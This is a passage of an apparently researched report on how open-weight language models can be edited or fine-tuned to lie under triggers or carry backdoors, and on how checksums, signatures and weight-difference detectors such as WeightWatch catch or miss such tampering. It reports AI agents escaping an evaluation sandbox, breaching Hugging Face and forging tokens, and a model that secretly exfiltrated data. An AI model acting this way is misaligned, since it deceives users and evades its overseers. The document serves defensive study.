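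*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) tested an even smaller edit, a rank-one change to the output matrix of one feed-forward block. On held-out tests, the edit scored 1.00 for risky economic decisions and 0.85 for insecure code, compared with 1.00 and 0.82 for rank-32 adapters on all layers. It did somewhat worse than the adapters on two versions of a game in which the model must get a user to say a secret word, scoring 0.66 and 0.56 against 0.72 and 0.68. The game is more relevant here because it rewards a hidden aim. The rank-one figures are for the best single layer in each task, so an editor who picked a layer in advance might do worse.

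These three studies show that a rank-one change can teach a model a behaviour and sometimes spread bad behaviour widely. But a model can give reckless financial advice without lying, and none of the studies measured whether the model's statements contradicted its beliefs.

### Lies under a trigger

Published LoRA adapters provide more direct evidence of targeted lies. Researchers building LIARS' BENCH, a benchmark for lie detectors, trained them to make models answer yes-or-no questions falsely when a message contains an irrelevant cue, such as a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) tested twelve combinations of model and cue, all with rank-32 adapters. Six met its criteria of at least 90% accuracy without the cue, at most 60% with it, and enough usable confidence reports. The six used versions of Gemma 3 27B, Llama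 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and gave 877 false answers to 1,200 prompts with the cue.

The models usually answer correctly when the cue is absent but answer falsely when the user has a woman's name, so they are lying to chosen users under the definition adopted earlier. Random answers could not explain this result, since they would be wrong only about half the time.

The behaviour is still crude, because the adapters reverse answers to short factual questions and the attacker does not choose a particular falsehood or supply arguments for it. Half the combinations failed the criteria. Asad and colleagues also found that some models reported high belief in their false answers, which makes it less clear that these models were lying. The cue might instead change which answer they treat as true.

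*DecepChain* (2025) trains models to produce plausible but misleading mathematical reasoning that leads to a wrong answer when a trigger is present, and to reason normally otherwise. It uses fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which is a far larger operation than computing a direction and subtracting it from some matrices.

### General dishonesty, suppressed doubt and targeted lies

The evidence that general honesty can be edited as easily as refusal is weak so far. A low-rank weight change has made a model more honest, but the evidence for making models less honest comes from steering, fine-tuning on bad examples, and a sparse edit with a small effect. To test the comparison directly, researchers could compute an honesty direction from contrasting prompts, remove it from the weights with the abliteration formula, and run MASK before and after with no instruction to lie. They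 could then add the direction as a bias, and use random directions of the same size as controls. A large fall in honesty, with beliefs and general ability intact, would show that honesty is about as easy to edit as refusal. No effect across several models would suggest that the truthful default does not depend on a single direction.

Suppressing doubt is the most likely of the three kinds of tampering to prove as easy as removing refusals, although researchers have done it deliberately only in one small model, with an activation edit. Fafuła's abliterated models suggest that a low-rank weight edit may even reduce expressions of doubt by accident. To test a deliberate weight edit, researchers could project the 20 features' directions out of the relevant feed-forward matrices and then ask the model questions it cannot answer. They would also need to check that it still answers easy questions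 correctly, because the edit might simply have damaged it.

Low-rank weight changes have made models tell targeted lies, but only as false yes-or-no answers under a cue, and only with trained rank-32 adapters. Grimes and colleagues tied refusals and harmful answers to whole subjects, whereas these adapters respond to a cue. Nobody has yet combined the two in a rank-one edit that makes a model tell a chosen, persuasive lie about one subject while it keeps the correct belief. A useful experiment would lower the rank of the adapters step by step from 32 to 1, replace the cue with a subject, and use indirect questions to check whether the model still relies on the truth elsewhere. Human readers would also have to judge whether the false answers are convincing, because an easily recognised lie would be of little use to an attacker.

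## What checksums, signatures and provenance records can prove

An edit to a model's honesty has to change the model's files, however well the edit works. A computer can detect any change to a file within minutes, without a theory of how models lie, if it has a trustworthy record of what the file should contain. Most of the difficulty is in getting that record.

### What a checksum establishes

SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value called a checksum, or digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. It splits the file into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in turn with the result so far, so the digest depends on every bit of the file. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

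Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with a given digest. Trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A download with the expected digest can therefore be treated as the expected file. A rank-one edit to millions of entries and a single flipped bit both produce a mismatch, and the mismatch doesn't show which change occurred.

As Tanveer notes, the value of an expected digest as evidence of provenance depends on how the user authenticates it. If someone edits a model and posts the edited file and its digest on the same page, every download will match. The match shows that the file arrived as the uploader posted it, but not who the uploader is or what they did to the model first. The user could detect the edit by comparing the file's digest with one from the original developer's own site or one recorded from an earlier, trusted download.

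### What signatures and public logs add

A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a key. The publisher generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a model, the publisher computes a digest for each file, lists the file names and digests, and signs the list with the private key. The user recomputes the digests, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the public key. An attacker who alters a file would have to alter the list too, but can't sign the new list as the publisher without the private key.

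The user still has to know who owns the public key. In NVIDIA's instructions for its NGC catalogue, the user downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate from an NVIDIA server, and runs the verification command from the OpenSSF signing library. The user therefore trusts that server to supply the right certificate. The instructions also explain that the installer can check the library's digest, which is sensible because a tampered library could report any signature as valid.

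Sigstore lets people sign with an account instead of a long-lived key. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to the account for a few minutes. The verification command in Sigstore's announcement requires the user to name both the identity they expect and the provider that confirms it. An attacker has no permanent private key to steal, but can sign as the account's owner by taking over the account.

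Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. The log computes a digest of each entry, then digests of pairs of digests, and so on until a single digest, the root, remains. Changing an old entry would change the root. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry, the operator supplies about 20 digests, from which the user can recompute the root. Monitors can also check that entries have only been added to the log since the previous root. The log also records the time of signing, which matters when certificates expire within minutes.

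### Who signs, and what hosts check

The OpenSSF specification has broad support. OpenSSF (2025) thanks contributors from Google, HiddenLayer, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. A company can contribute to a standard without signing its own models, but NVIDIA does sign its own. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the specification is part of NGC and Google's Kaggle.

HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write this standard, lists Sigstore, key pairs from commercial providers and self-signed certificates among the options for signing a model. Anyone can put any name on a self-signed certificate, so it doesn't prove who signed the model unless the user obtained the certificate through a channel they trust.

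Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 digests of large files and lets publishers sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository. It also controls who can publish under a name. According to Huynh and Hardouin, only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models to EleutherAI's page, which is why their PoisonGPT attack needed a misspelled version of the name. But the displayed digest comes from the same host as the file, so it will reveal a damaged download but not necessarily a file that an intruder has replaced on the host.

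TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open Source AI* proposes that hosting platforms enforce signing. That would make it harder to publish an edited model anonymously, but an attacker could still sign one under their own account.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why users might want evidence that does not depend on the host. AI agents escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and reached Hugging Face's production systems. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, July 16, 2026) stated that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

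Hugging Face's technical report followed on July 27. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents gained write access to source code and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change. The review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and the images and packages matched their expected digests. The agents had also recovered a key for signing login tokens and used it to issue themselves valid tokens. Those tokens were unrelated to model signing, but a valid signature on a model likewise shows only that the signer had the key, whether or not they were authorised to use it.

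*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns against merging separate questions, such as whether the agents could write to a system and whether they changed anything in it. It also describes the company's findings as limited to what the investigators examined. Four accounts had been published by August 26, including one by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, and breached.company (2026) reports that they corroborate each other on the forensics.

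Users therefore have good reason to believe that the hosted models are intact. But finding no evidence of tampering gives weaker assurance than matching each model to a digest from outside the host. Anyone who needs the stronger assurance for a particular model can check its files against digests they recorded before July 9, when the agents' campaign began, or against the publisher's signature if there is one.

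### Exact copies and imitations

An exact copy of a signed release is the easiest to check because its signature verifies wherever the copy came from. The user doesn't need to trust the mirror, cache or network that delivered it.

When an attacker re-uploads an edited model under a similar name, signatures protect users only if they insist on one and learn the right publisher's identity from somewhere other than the suspect page. If the attacker keeps the original signature, verification fails. If the attacker leaves the signature out, there is nothing to verify, and a user who is used to unsigned models will probably carry on. If the attacker signs the edited model, verification succeeds for the attacker's identity.

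In May 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open model, to Hugging Face. The fake carried malware that steals information. The security blog infosecge (2026) reports that the uploader copied the model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word. HiddenLayer reported the fake about two days after its downloads began to climb. The case is evidence that people fall for copied names and descriptions, but not that anyone has distributed a lying model this way.

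A correct name can also lead to the wrong files. If a publisher deletes an account and the host lets someone else register the name, software that fetches the model by name will receive the new account holder's files. It will reject them if it also checks them against a recorded digest of the originals.

### Quantised conversions

Quantising a model to save memory changes its stored numbers. In a simple scheme, a group of weights shares a scale s, and the converter replaces each weight w with the integer q = round(w/s). The running model uses sq in place of w. With s = 0.1, the weights 0.70, −0.31 and 0.12 are stored as 7, −3 and 1, and the model runs with 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1.

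A converted file contains different bytes from the original, so its digest differs and the original publisher's signature can't verify it. A user who compares digests will see a mismatch whether the converter only rounded the weights or also edited them.

A user can still check a converted file against the signed original by repeating the conversion. The user downloads the original, verifies its signature, runs the same version of the same converter with the same settings, and compares the digest of the result with that of the suspect file. This works if the conversion is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same bytes. A match shows that the suspect file is what the converter makes from the signed original, with nothing added. Conversion takes far less computation than training, and one trusted organisation could do it for everyone and sign the results.

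Several things can prevent an exact match. The converter may write a date or version number into the file. Some methods choose their rounding by running the model on sample text, so the user needs the same text, and small differences in arithmetic between chips can change the result. For simple rounding, the user can instead check that each restored weight lies within s/2 of the original. The errors in the example are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, all below the limit of 0.05. A larger error means that something other than rounding changed the weight. This check is weaker than a matching digest because it accepts any difference within the limit, and it doesn't suit methods that adjust some weights to compensate for rounding others.

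Even careful users can treat a conversion as the original. In its first statement on the break-in, Hugging Face said it had analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, from the developer's own page. The later technical report, as noze recounts, named NVIDIA's quantised version. NVIDIA's signature on such a file would show that NVIDIA had produced it. Linking the file to the developer's release would take another record, ideally a signed statement giving the digests of the input and output, and the converter and settings used. Anyone could then test that statement by repeating the conversion.

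### Fine-tunes by third parties

A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its original, so the original's signature can't verify it. The fine-tuner can sign the new model to establish who is responsible for it, and a provenance record can identify the base model by its digest. But neither the signature nor the record limits what the fine-tuner may have changed.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University and the company Semgrep, described an experiment that shows how cheaply someone can abuse that freedom. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"), reports that Paxton-Fear first trained an open-weight model to change its coding style. The model kept the new style even when explicitly told to return to the old one. Paxton-Fear then used ten training examples to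 make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The model also wrote flawed code for new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas, and Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

Antipov does not name the models or give a success rate, so the result is hard to compare with published attacks. The experiment also did not test what the model believed about its code, so the insecure code was not necessarily a lie. But the finding matters for authentication because Paxton-Fear could have signed the poisoned model, and every signature check would have passed.

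Antipov also describes an earlier demonstration that comes closer to deception on a chosen subject. David Kaplan, who leads AI security at Origin, built a model that stole data during drug-development work, sending it out through an email tool without telling the user.

The third-party models most likely to raise this problem are already common. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 Hugging Face models with "abliterated" in their names, mostly from individuals. All of them differ from their originals, and the researchers ask how a user could tell if someone had also added a backdoor.

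Users could also check some of these models by repeating the edits that produced them. Abliteration is a fixed calculation once the refusal direction is known, so if a publisher released the direction, the base model's digest and the code, anyone could recompute the edit and compare files. Merging a LoRA adapter is also a fixed calculation. If the fine-tuner publishes the adapter separately, the user can verify the base model against its developer's signature, and only the adapter remains in doubt. To decide whether an authentic fine-tune is harmless, the user still has to examine how its weights differ from the base model's.

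### Why a tampered copy can pass a lineage test

Lineage tests check whether one model was derived from another. They are useful when a model's maker conceals or misstates its origin, for example to evade a licence. One kind compares the two models' weights. Another gives both models the same prompts and checks whether their answers agree more than unrelated models' answers do. A model's owner can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a set reply to a secret phrase, then later try the phrase on a suspected copy.

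These tests detect tampering poorly because they have to tolerate fine-tuning, which a descendant has usually been through. Suppose a test treats each weight matrix as one long vector and measures the cosine of the angle between the original and edited versions, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the edit is 1% as long as the original vector, the cosine is at least 0.99995. Any test that accepts ordinary fine-tunes as relatives would also accept the edited copy.

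Comparing outputs can give the same reassurance. Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2, described earlier, had an average KL divergence from the original of 0.000015 on eight ordinary prompts. Two copies of the smaller model GPT-2, which Tanveer fine-tuned identically except for the random seed, differed by 0.0566. The ratio between these figures means little because the models are different, but the backdoored model would look extremely close to its parent in an output test without the trigger. A planted fingerprint would probably survive a narrow edit too, since the edit need not change the model's response to the secret phrase.

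A positive result therefore supports the claim that a model comes from a certain family. It can still help a defender who has lost track of the model's history by suggesting which clean original to compare it with.

### Files beside the weights

Besides its weights, a model release includes a tokenizer, configuration files, a chat template and sometimes custom code. The template can insert text that the user never sees, including instructions to answer falsely on some subject, while the weights stay exactly as the developer released them. Even an accidental mismatch can matter, as Fafuła found when an outdated template garbled a model's instructions.

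The OpenSSF format can protect these files too if publishers use it fully, because one signature can cover a whole collection of files in any format. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk, extends the method to datasets and other associated files. The user's software should also reject any file not on the signed list, since otherwise an attacker could add a file without altering the existing ones. Even then, the signature covers only what the publisher released. A company that runs the model can add its own system prompt, and no signature on the download will reveal it.

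### Tampering before the signature

A signature also covers anything an insider changed before signing, so Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) overstates what verification proves when it describes it as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues argue that the integrity of weights is a security concern for in-house models as well as third-party ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise calls for protection from development through deployment.

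A provenance record can also cover training. In attested training, a secure chip computes digests of the training code, the data and the finished weights, then uses a key that the operator cannot extract to sign a statement linking them. AICert, the tool that Huynh and Hardouin promoted, was meant to supply such proofs. If someone edits the weights afterwards, their new digest won't match the one in the statement.

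Attestation requires the user to trust the chip's maker, and for a large model the record has to cover thousands of processors and every stage between them. The record also identifies the training data without establishing that it is accurate, so a developer who trains a model on documents that contain a false claim will still get a valid record. If the data is secret, outsiders see only its digest and can't check for the false claim.

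The other option is to repeat the training and compare the weights, which Huynh and Hardouin considered practically impossible because of randomness. Some of that randomness arises because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. Developers can fix the order and the random seeds, though this usually slows training. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for small jobs on identical hardware, but cost remains an obstacle for large models.

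Spot checks would take less computation but would probably miss an edit made in a single stage of training. If a developer saves the model at the end of each of 1,000 stages and an auditor repeats 50 stages chosen at random, the auditor has a 5% chance of repeating the one an insider edited. It would be better to repeat every step after the main training run, including fine-tuning, merging and conversion, because these steps take comparatively little computation and are where an insider could most easily add a last-minute edit.

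Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that no one yet has tools that reliably detect tampering in a model, and calls for independent auditors and provenance standards. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* accepts the call for provenance but treats tampering as an integrity problem rather than a failure of reverse engineering. Its remedies are attested lineage, reproducible training and tamper-evident files. flyingpenguin's argument is stronger for edits made after an honest release, because a digest detects them without anyone having to understand the weights. If a supplier trains or edits a model dishonestly and then signs it, the auditors Semgrep calls for would still have to examine the model.

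## Reading tampering from the difference between two models' weights

A defender who has the clean original can subtract its weights from the suspect model's, one matrix at a time. Any non-zero difference proves that the matrix was changed. A ROME edit changes one matrix, abliteration changes matrices in every layer, and ordinary fine-tuning changes much of the model. A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from the original, so the defender also has to work out what the changes do.

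### The main directions of a change

The usual tool for this is singular value decomposition, which splits a weight difference ΔW into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the layer's input, and each u is a direction in its output. All have length one, and the v's are perpendicular to one another, as are the u's. The singular values σ measure the strength of each part, strongest first. For an input z, the first part adds u₁, scaled by σ₁ and by the component of z along v₁.

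A rank-one edit has only one part. In the earlier ROME example, the change to the matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Its decomposition gives σ₁ = 1.41, u₁ = (−0.71, 0.71) and v₁ = (1, 0), and the other singular value is zero. In a real file, rounding adds many tiny singular values, but the single large one still stands out. The defender can also use u₁ and v₁ to work out the form of the edit. For ROME, u₁ is the direction the edit adds to the output, and v₁ determines which inputs activate it. For abliteration, u₁ is the refusal direction in every edited matrix, though its sign is arbitrary.

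Fine-tuning can hide such an edit. Suppose fine-tuning also added 3 to every entry of the small matrix. The difference now has rows (2, 3) and (4, 3), and its singular values are 6.09 and 0.99. The output direction closest to the edit's is (−0.82, 0.58), which no longer matches exactly and belongs to the smaller singular value. The strongest direction comes mostly from the fine-tuning, so a defender who looked only at that direction would miss the edit.

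How hard an edit is to detect among fine-tuning changes depends on the structure of those changes. Suppose fine-tuning changed each entry of the 4,096 by 14,336 Llama matrix by an independent random amount of typical size s. The whole change would have length 7,663s (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), but its largest singular value would be only about s(√4,096 + √14,336), or 184s. A rank-one edit longer than 184s would stand out, even though 184s is only 2.4% of the length of the fine-tuning's change.

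Unlike random noise, real fine-tuning has strong directions of its own. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, measured them in three fully fine-tuned models. In the median layer, the 16 strongest directions held only 15–19% of the squared length of the change to the feed-forward output matrix. A list of the top 16 therefore leaves out most of the change and could miss a weak edit.

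A trained backdoor may be near the top of the list. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if training repeatedly corrects a matrix's output for one fixed input, the corrections add up to a rank-one change. A trigger phrase that recurs throughout the training data gives the early layers nearly the same input each time, so the weight changes it causes may accumulate in one direction. Training on varied examples of a lie about a broad subject would spread the change over more directions.

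### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan built WeightWatch on the idea that the strongest directions in the weight difference correspond to newly learned behaviour. For each layer, it decomposes the differences in the two matrices through which the attention and feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each.

WeightWatch then monitors the model while it runs. For every token, it computes the cosine similarity between the layer's activation and each direction, and it records the lowest and highest values seen in ordinary conversations. If a value in a new conversation falls more than 0.01 outside the range for any direction, WeightWatch flags the conversation and widens the range. This method detects tampering only when someone uses the trigger.

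Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. They used 50,000 public chatbot conversations as ordinary traffic.

| Training method | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged (%) | Ordinary conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100 | 0.36 |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100 | 0.38 |
| LoRA | Any of several words | 66.7 | 0.24 |
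| LoRA | A phrase giving the year | 100 | 0.42 |
| LoRA | A phrase mentioning OpenAI | 100 | 0.20 |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100 | 0.56 |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100 | 0.59 |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3 | 0.60 |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.8 | 0.70 |

They summarise these results as detection of 93–100% of triggered completions with false positives below 1%, but that is true of only eight of the nine setups. They suggest that the ninth scored low because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with rare words, WeightWatch still flagged only 69.7% of completions, so common words explain little of the gap.

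The full fine-tunes were also an easy test because half of the 1,252 examples used for each contained the full trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what the model learned. If a supplier mixed a few poisoned examples into a much larger legitimate dataset, the backdoor might not be among the top 20 directions. The models trained by poisoned reinforcement learning are better evidence because they received real safety training at the same time.

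Another test of WeightWatch involved something closer to a targeted falsehood. Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 on altered facts about the Harry Potter books to make it forget them. Asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the books, the model says it comes from a "Harry Huggins" story. WeightWatch flagged 91% of the model's completions about Harry Potter and 1.79% of ordinary ones. When the flagged directions were removed from its activations, the model mentioned Harry Potter again but wrongly named R. L. Stine as the author.

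For this test, Zhong and Raghunathan first removed conversations about Harry Potter from the ordinary traffic. A defender who doesn't know the subject of a lie can't do that. If the lie concerned vaccines, ordinary users would ask about vaccines during calibration, and WeightWatch would treat the resulting activations as normal.

The defender could instead read the conversations that set the limits of each range. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this with unfiltered traffic, 94 of these conversations (1.8%) mentioned Harry Potter, compared with at most 0.1% for five other models. This clue is useful, but the defender would have to notice it among thousands of other conversations. Some subjects may leave no clue. In OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, but none of their summaries of the strongest directions mentioned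 politics. They say the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

### How loose the limit on false alarms is

Zhong and Raghunathan also derive an upper limit on WeightWatch's false positive rate. If WeightWatch has processed n − 1 ordinary conversations and the next one comes from the same source, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the lowest value for any one direction. The new one therefore falls below the previous range with probability 1/n, and above it with the same probability. Adding these probabilities over t directions gives a false positive rate of at most 2t/n, ignoring smaller terms.

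A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions, so the limit is 2,560/n. With fewer than 2,560 calibration conversations, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. Zhong and Raghunathan used 45,000 of their 50,000 conversations for calibration and the rest for testing, which gives a limit of about 5.7%. The rates in the table are 8 to 28 times lower. Their implementation skips the last three layers but keeps separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens, which raises the limit to 4,640/n.

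The limit is loose because it adds the chances for all directions as if no conversation could be extreme in two of them at once, but an unusual conversation, such as one in a rare language, is probably extreme in many. The 0.01 margin also prevents some false alarms. The measured rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, which is more useful for planning than the limit. But the derivation assumes that future conversations resemble past ones, so a new group of users could cause many more false alarms.

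### Training a model to describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. Unlike monitoring, this method can warn a defender before someone uses the trigger.

The researchers first made 4,760 fine-tunes of the same original model, each with a rank-one change to every linear layer. Each fine-tune mentioned one topic, such as the NBA, in its answers, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained a single rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these models so that each one, with the adapter attached, would answer "What topic were you trained on?" with its own topic. Because the adapter was the same for every model, it had to use the differences in their weights to produce the right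 answers.

For the 100 remaining models, another language model scored the answers from 1 (almost unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical to the true topic). The average was 4.76 for models based on Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for those based on Gemma 3 4B. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21 and 1.12. An AI agent that could question both the original and the fine-tuned model also did poorly, even with 100 questions for each Qwen model.

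The adapter also worked on higher-rank changes and on full fine-tunes, though less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B. It still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. This is the best evidence so far that a defender can read the meaning of a rank-one change from the weights without knowing its trigger.

The method has two serious failures. First, an adapter works only for the kind of change it was trained on. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to recover the headline behind a set of news stories. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics, no better than asking without an adapter. Second, the method couldn't recover triggers. When they trained adapters to report the secret code, none got any of the 100 test models right, whichever of the five original models they used. They suggest that this task may be inherently harder,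 just as someone reading a program can see that it sometimes prints "yes" without knowing which password triggers it.

A defender would probably need to train an adapter on thousands of models with known lies to find lies this way. Every test model had a hidden behaviour and little else, so the scores don't show what an adapter would output for a model with no hidden behaviour, or for one that combines a lie with a large legitimate fine-tune.

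### Language models as readers of weights

A general-purpose language model might read weights without special training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools, and it identified the game as Breakout. GPT-6 Astra also changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B to fix a fault that caused endless loops of reasoning, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

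In an experiment on honesty, they fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model. One was honest and the other was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to Bulut, the language model that compared them could not pick out the sycophantic version from the weights alone in four attempts. It succeeded when it also received attention patterns recorded while the two versions ran.

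Four attempts are too few to show that the task is impossible. Maier (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Weight-Space Programming* of some of the post's successes, which rest on three or four correct answers. But the failure suggests that a change in honesty is harder to read from the weights than the purpose of a small network. A sycophantic model doesn't favour any particular word that a reader could look for.

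A defender who already knows which trait to look for might do better. The post *steering language models with weight arithmetic* trains two small fine-tunes, one towards a trait such as sycophancy and one towards its opposite, and subtracts one weight change from the other to get a direction in weight space. It reports preliminary evidence that such directions can reveal a trait as it emerges in training, without needing an input that makes the model misbehave.

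Another method compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Each neuron in a feed-forward block writes one fixed vector to the residual stream, in an amount that depends on the input. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that this comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights. They applied it to models with planted backdoors and to cases of emergent misalignment, but not to targeted lies.

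### A one-page summary of the change

Bulut reports the most careful measurements of how often a language model can find a backdoor this way. In the scenario, a small team commissions a fine-tune of a model that writes code for web requests. The supplier's version works normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase, such as "This is for the Beech trial." It then writes code that contacts a different host, such as billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

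Bulut made 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, most of them clean, and checked how each behaved before reviewing it. A fixed script then reduced each model's weight difference to one page with two tables of 40 rows. One table covers every layer. It lists the words whose vectors lie closest to any of the 16 strongest directions from each matrix that writes to the residual stream, or to the directions of the 32 most altered neurons in each layer.

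The other table covers only the last feed-forward block, but uses the whole change in its weights. The script takes each token that appears in the correct answers to six example tasks, feeds its vector to the block with the old weights and then with the new ones, and lists the words that the change favours. In a typical row for a backdoored model, the change favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". The page also gives the number of clean fine-tunes, made by the defender for comparison, that show the same effect, but it cannot show the trigger.

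GPT-6 Astra read the page, the example tasks and a short statement of what the fine-tune was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and described the redirection correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the redirection, it flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on those rows. When the statement allowed the redirection, it flagged only one.

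The detection rate fell from 15 of 16 models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the training data to 11 of 16 when they made up 4%, the lowest share Bulut tested. This drop would be expected if fine-tuning can hide a change.

A false positive rate of 2.2% is good for an experiment but would matter in regular use. If one supplier in a thousand planted such a backdoor, about 26 of every 27 alarms would be false.

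The method was also tuned to one kind of backdoor. It found 14 of 16 redirections to a destination Bulut had not used when designing the page, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request and none of the 12 that changed one character of the host name. Another language model proposed two other harmful changes, and the method found 2 of the 16 models with those changes.

Bulut did not test false statements, but these results suggest that the easiest lies to find would be those that replace a name, such as "Armstrong" with "Gagarin". Such a lie resembles the redirection, and a defender could include questions about the moon landing in the example tasks. A changed digit in a date or a dose might be as hard to find as the changed character. A persuasive false argument might be even harder to find, because it would alter many words in different places.

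### A simple script and a comparison of outputs

This method depends mostly on the steps before the language model reads anything. Bulut also wrote a short script that flags a page if the change strongly favours a new word inside a host name or path. The script also found 40 of the 47 backdoors, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Across all the main tests, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on models that should be flagged and the accuracy on models that should not) was 92.8% for the language model and 88.8% for the script. The difference was not statistically significant.

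A test that runs both models and takes little compute did at least as well as reading the weights. In this output comparison, the original and the fine-tuned model each process the six example tasks together with their correct answers. A script records every word to which the fine-tuned model gives at least twice the probability that the original does, and GPT-6 Astra reads the resulting page. None of the tasks contains the trigger, but the backdoor still shows because the altered model gives "invalid" a slightly higher probability where it should write "test", even without the trigger.

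| Reader and evidence | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged | Clean LoRA adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Language model, outputs | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Script, outputs | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The language model does better with outputs than with weights. This advantage is far too large to be due to chance on adapters, but could be due to chance on full fine-tunes (p = 0.07). Comparing outputs takes only twelve passes through the models, so a defender who has a clean original and reads the weights has little reason not to compare outputs as well. But the output comparison depends on the leak, and on example tasks that cover the right subject.

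The method also worked in a small trial on a one-billion-parameter model, where GPT-6 Astra used the weights to flag all 9 backdoored models and didn't flag any of the 27 clean ones. A second commercial model, Gemini 4 Argon, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the smaller models. An open-weight model that Bulut ran locally found none of the 47 backdoors, so a defender may need a frontier model to read the page.

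### Why the failure on adapters matters

The failure on LoRA adapters matters because an adapter is one of the most likely forms of low-rank tampering. All 48 backdoored adapters had rank 8 or 16 and had learned the redirection. If low-rank changes were easier to understand, the method should have done better on these adapters than on full fine-tunes. A defender can tell from the singular values that such a change is low-rank without knowing what it does.

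However, the result may be due more to the page than to adapters. Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table based on the last feed-forward block, which showed the redirection most clearly in full fine-tunes, was empty. The other table listed a form of "invalid" on only 7 of the 48 pages.

Weak directions that the script left out cannot explain this, because an adapter of rank 8 or 16 on these attention matrices can change what each head writes in at most 16 directions, and the script keeps 16. More likely, the script misses the signal because it compares each direction with the vocabulary immediately. An altered attention block may write a signal that resembles no particular word until later, unaltered layers turn it into "invalid". Nobody has tested this explanation.

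Other results also show that low-rank changes can be readable. Goel and colleagues recovered hidden topics from rank-one changes, although those changes altered the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices. WeightWatch flagged every triggered completion in four of the five LoRA models. It used directions from the weights, but it also ran the model.

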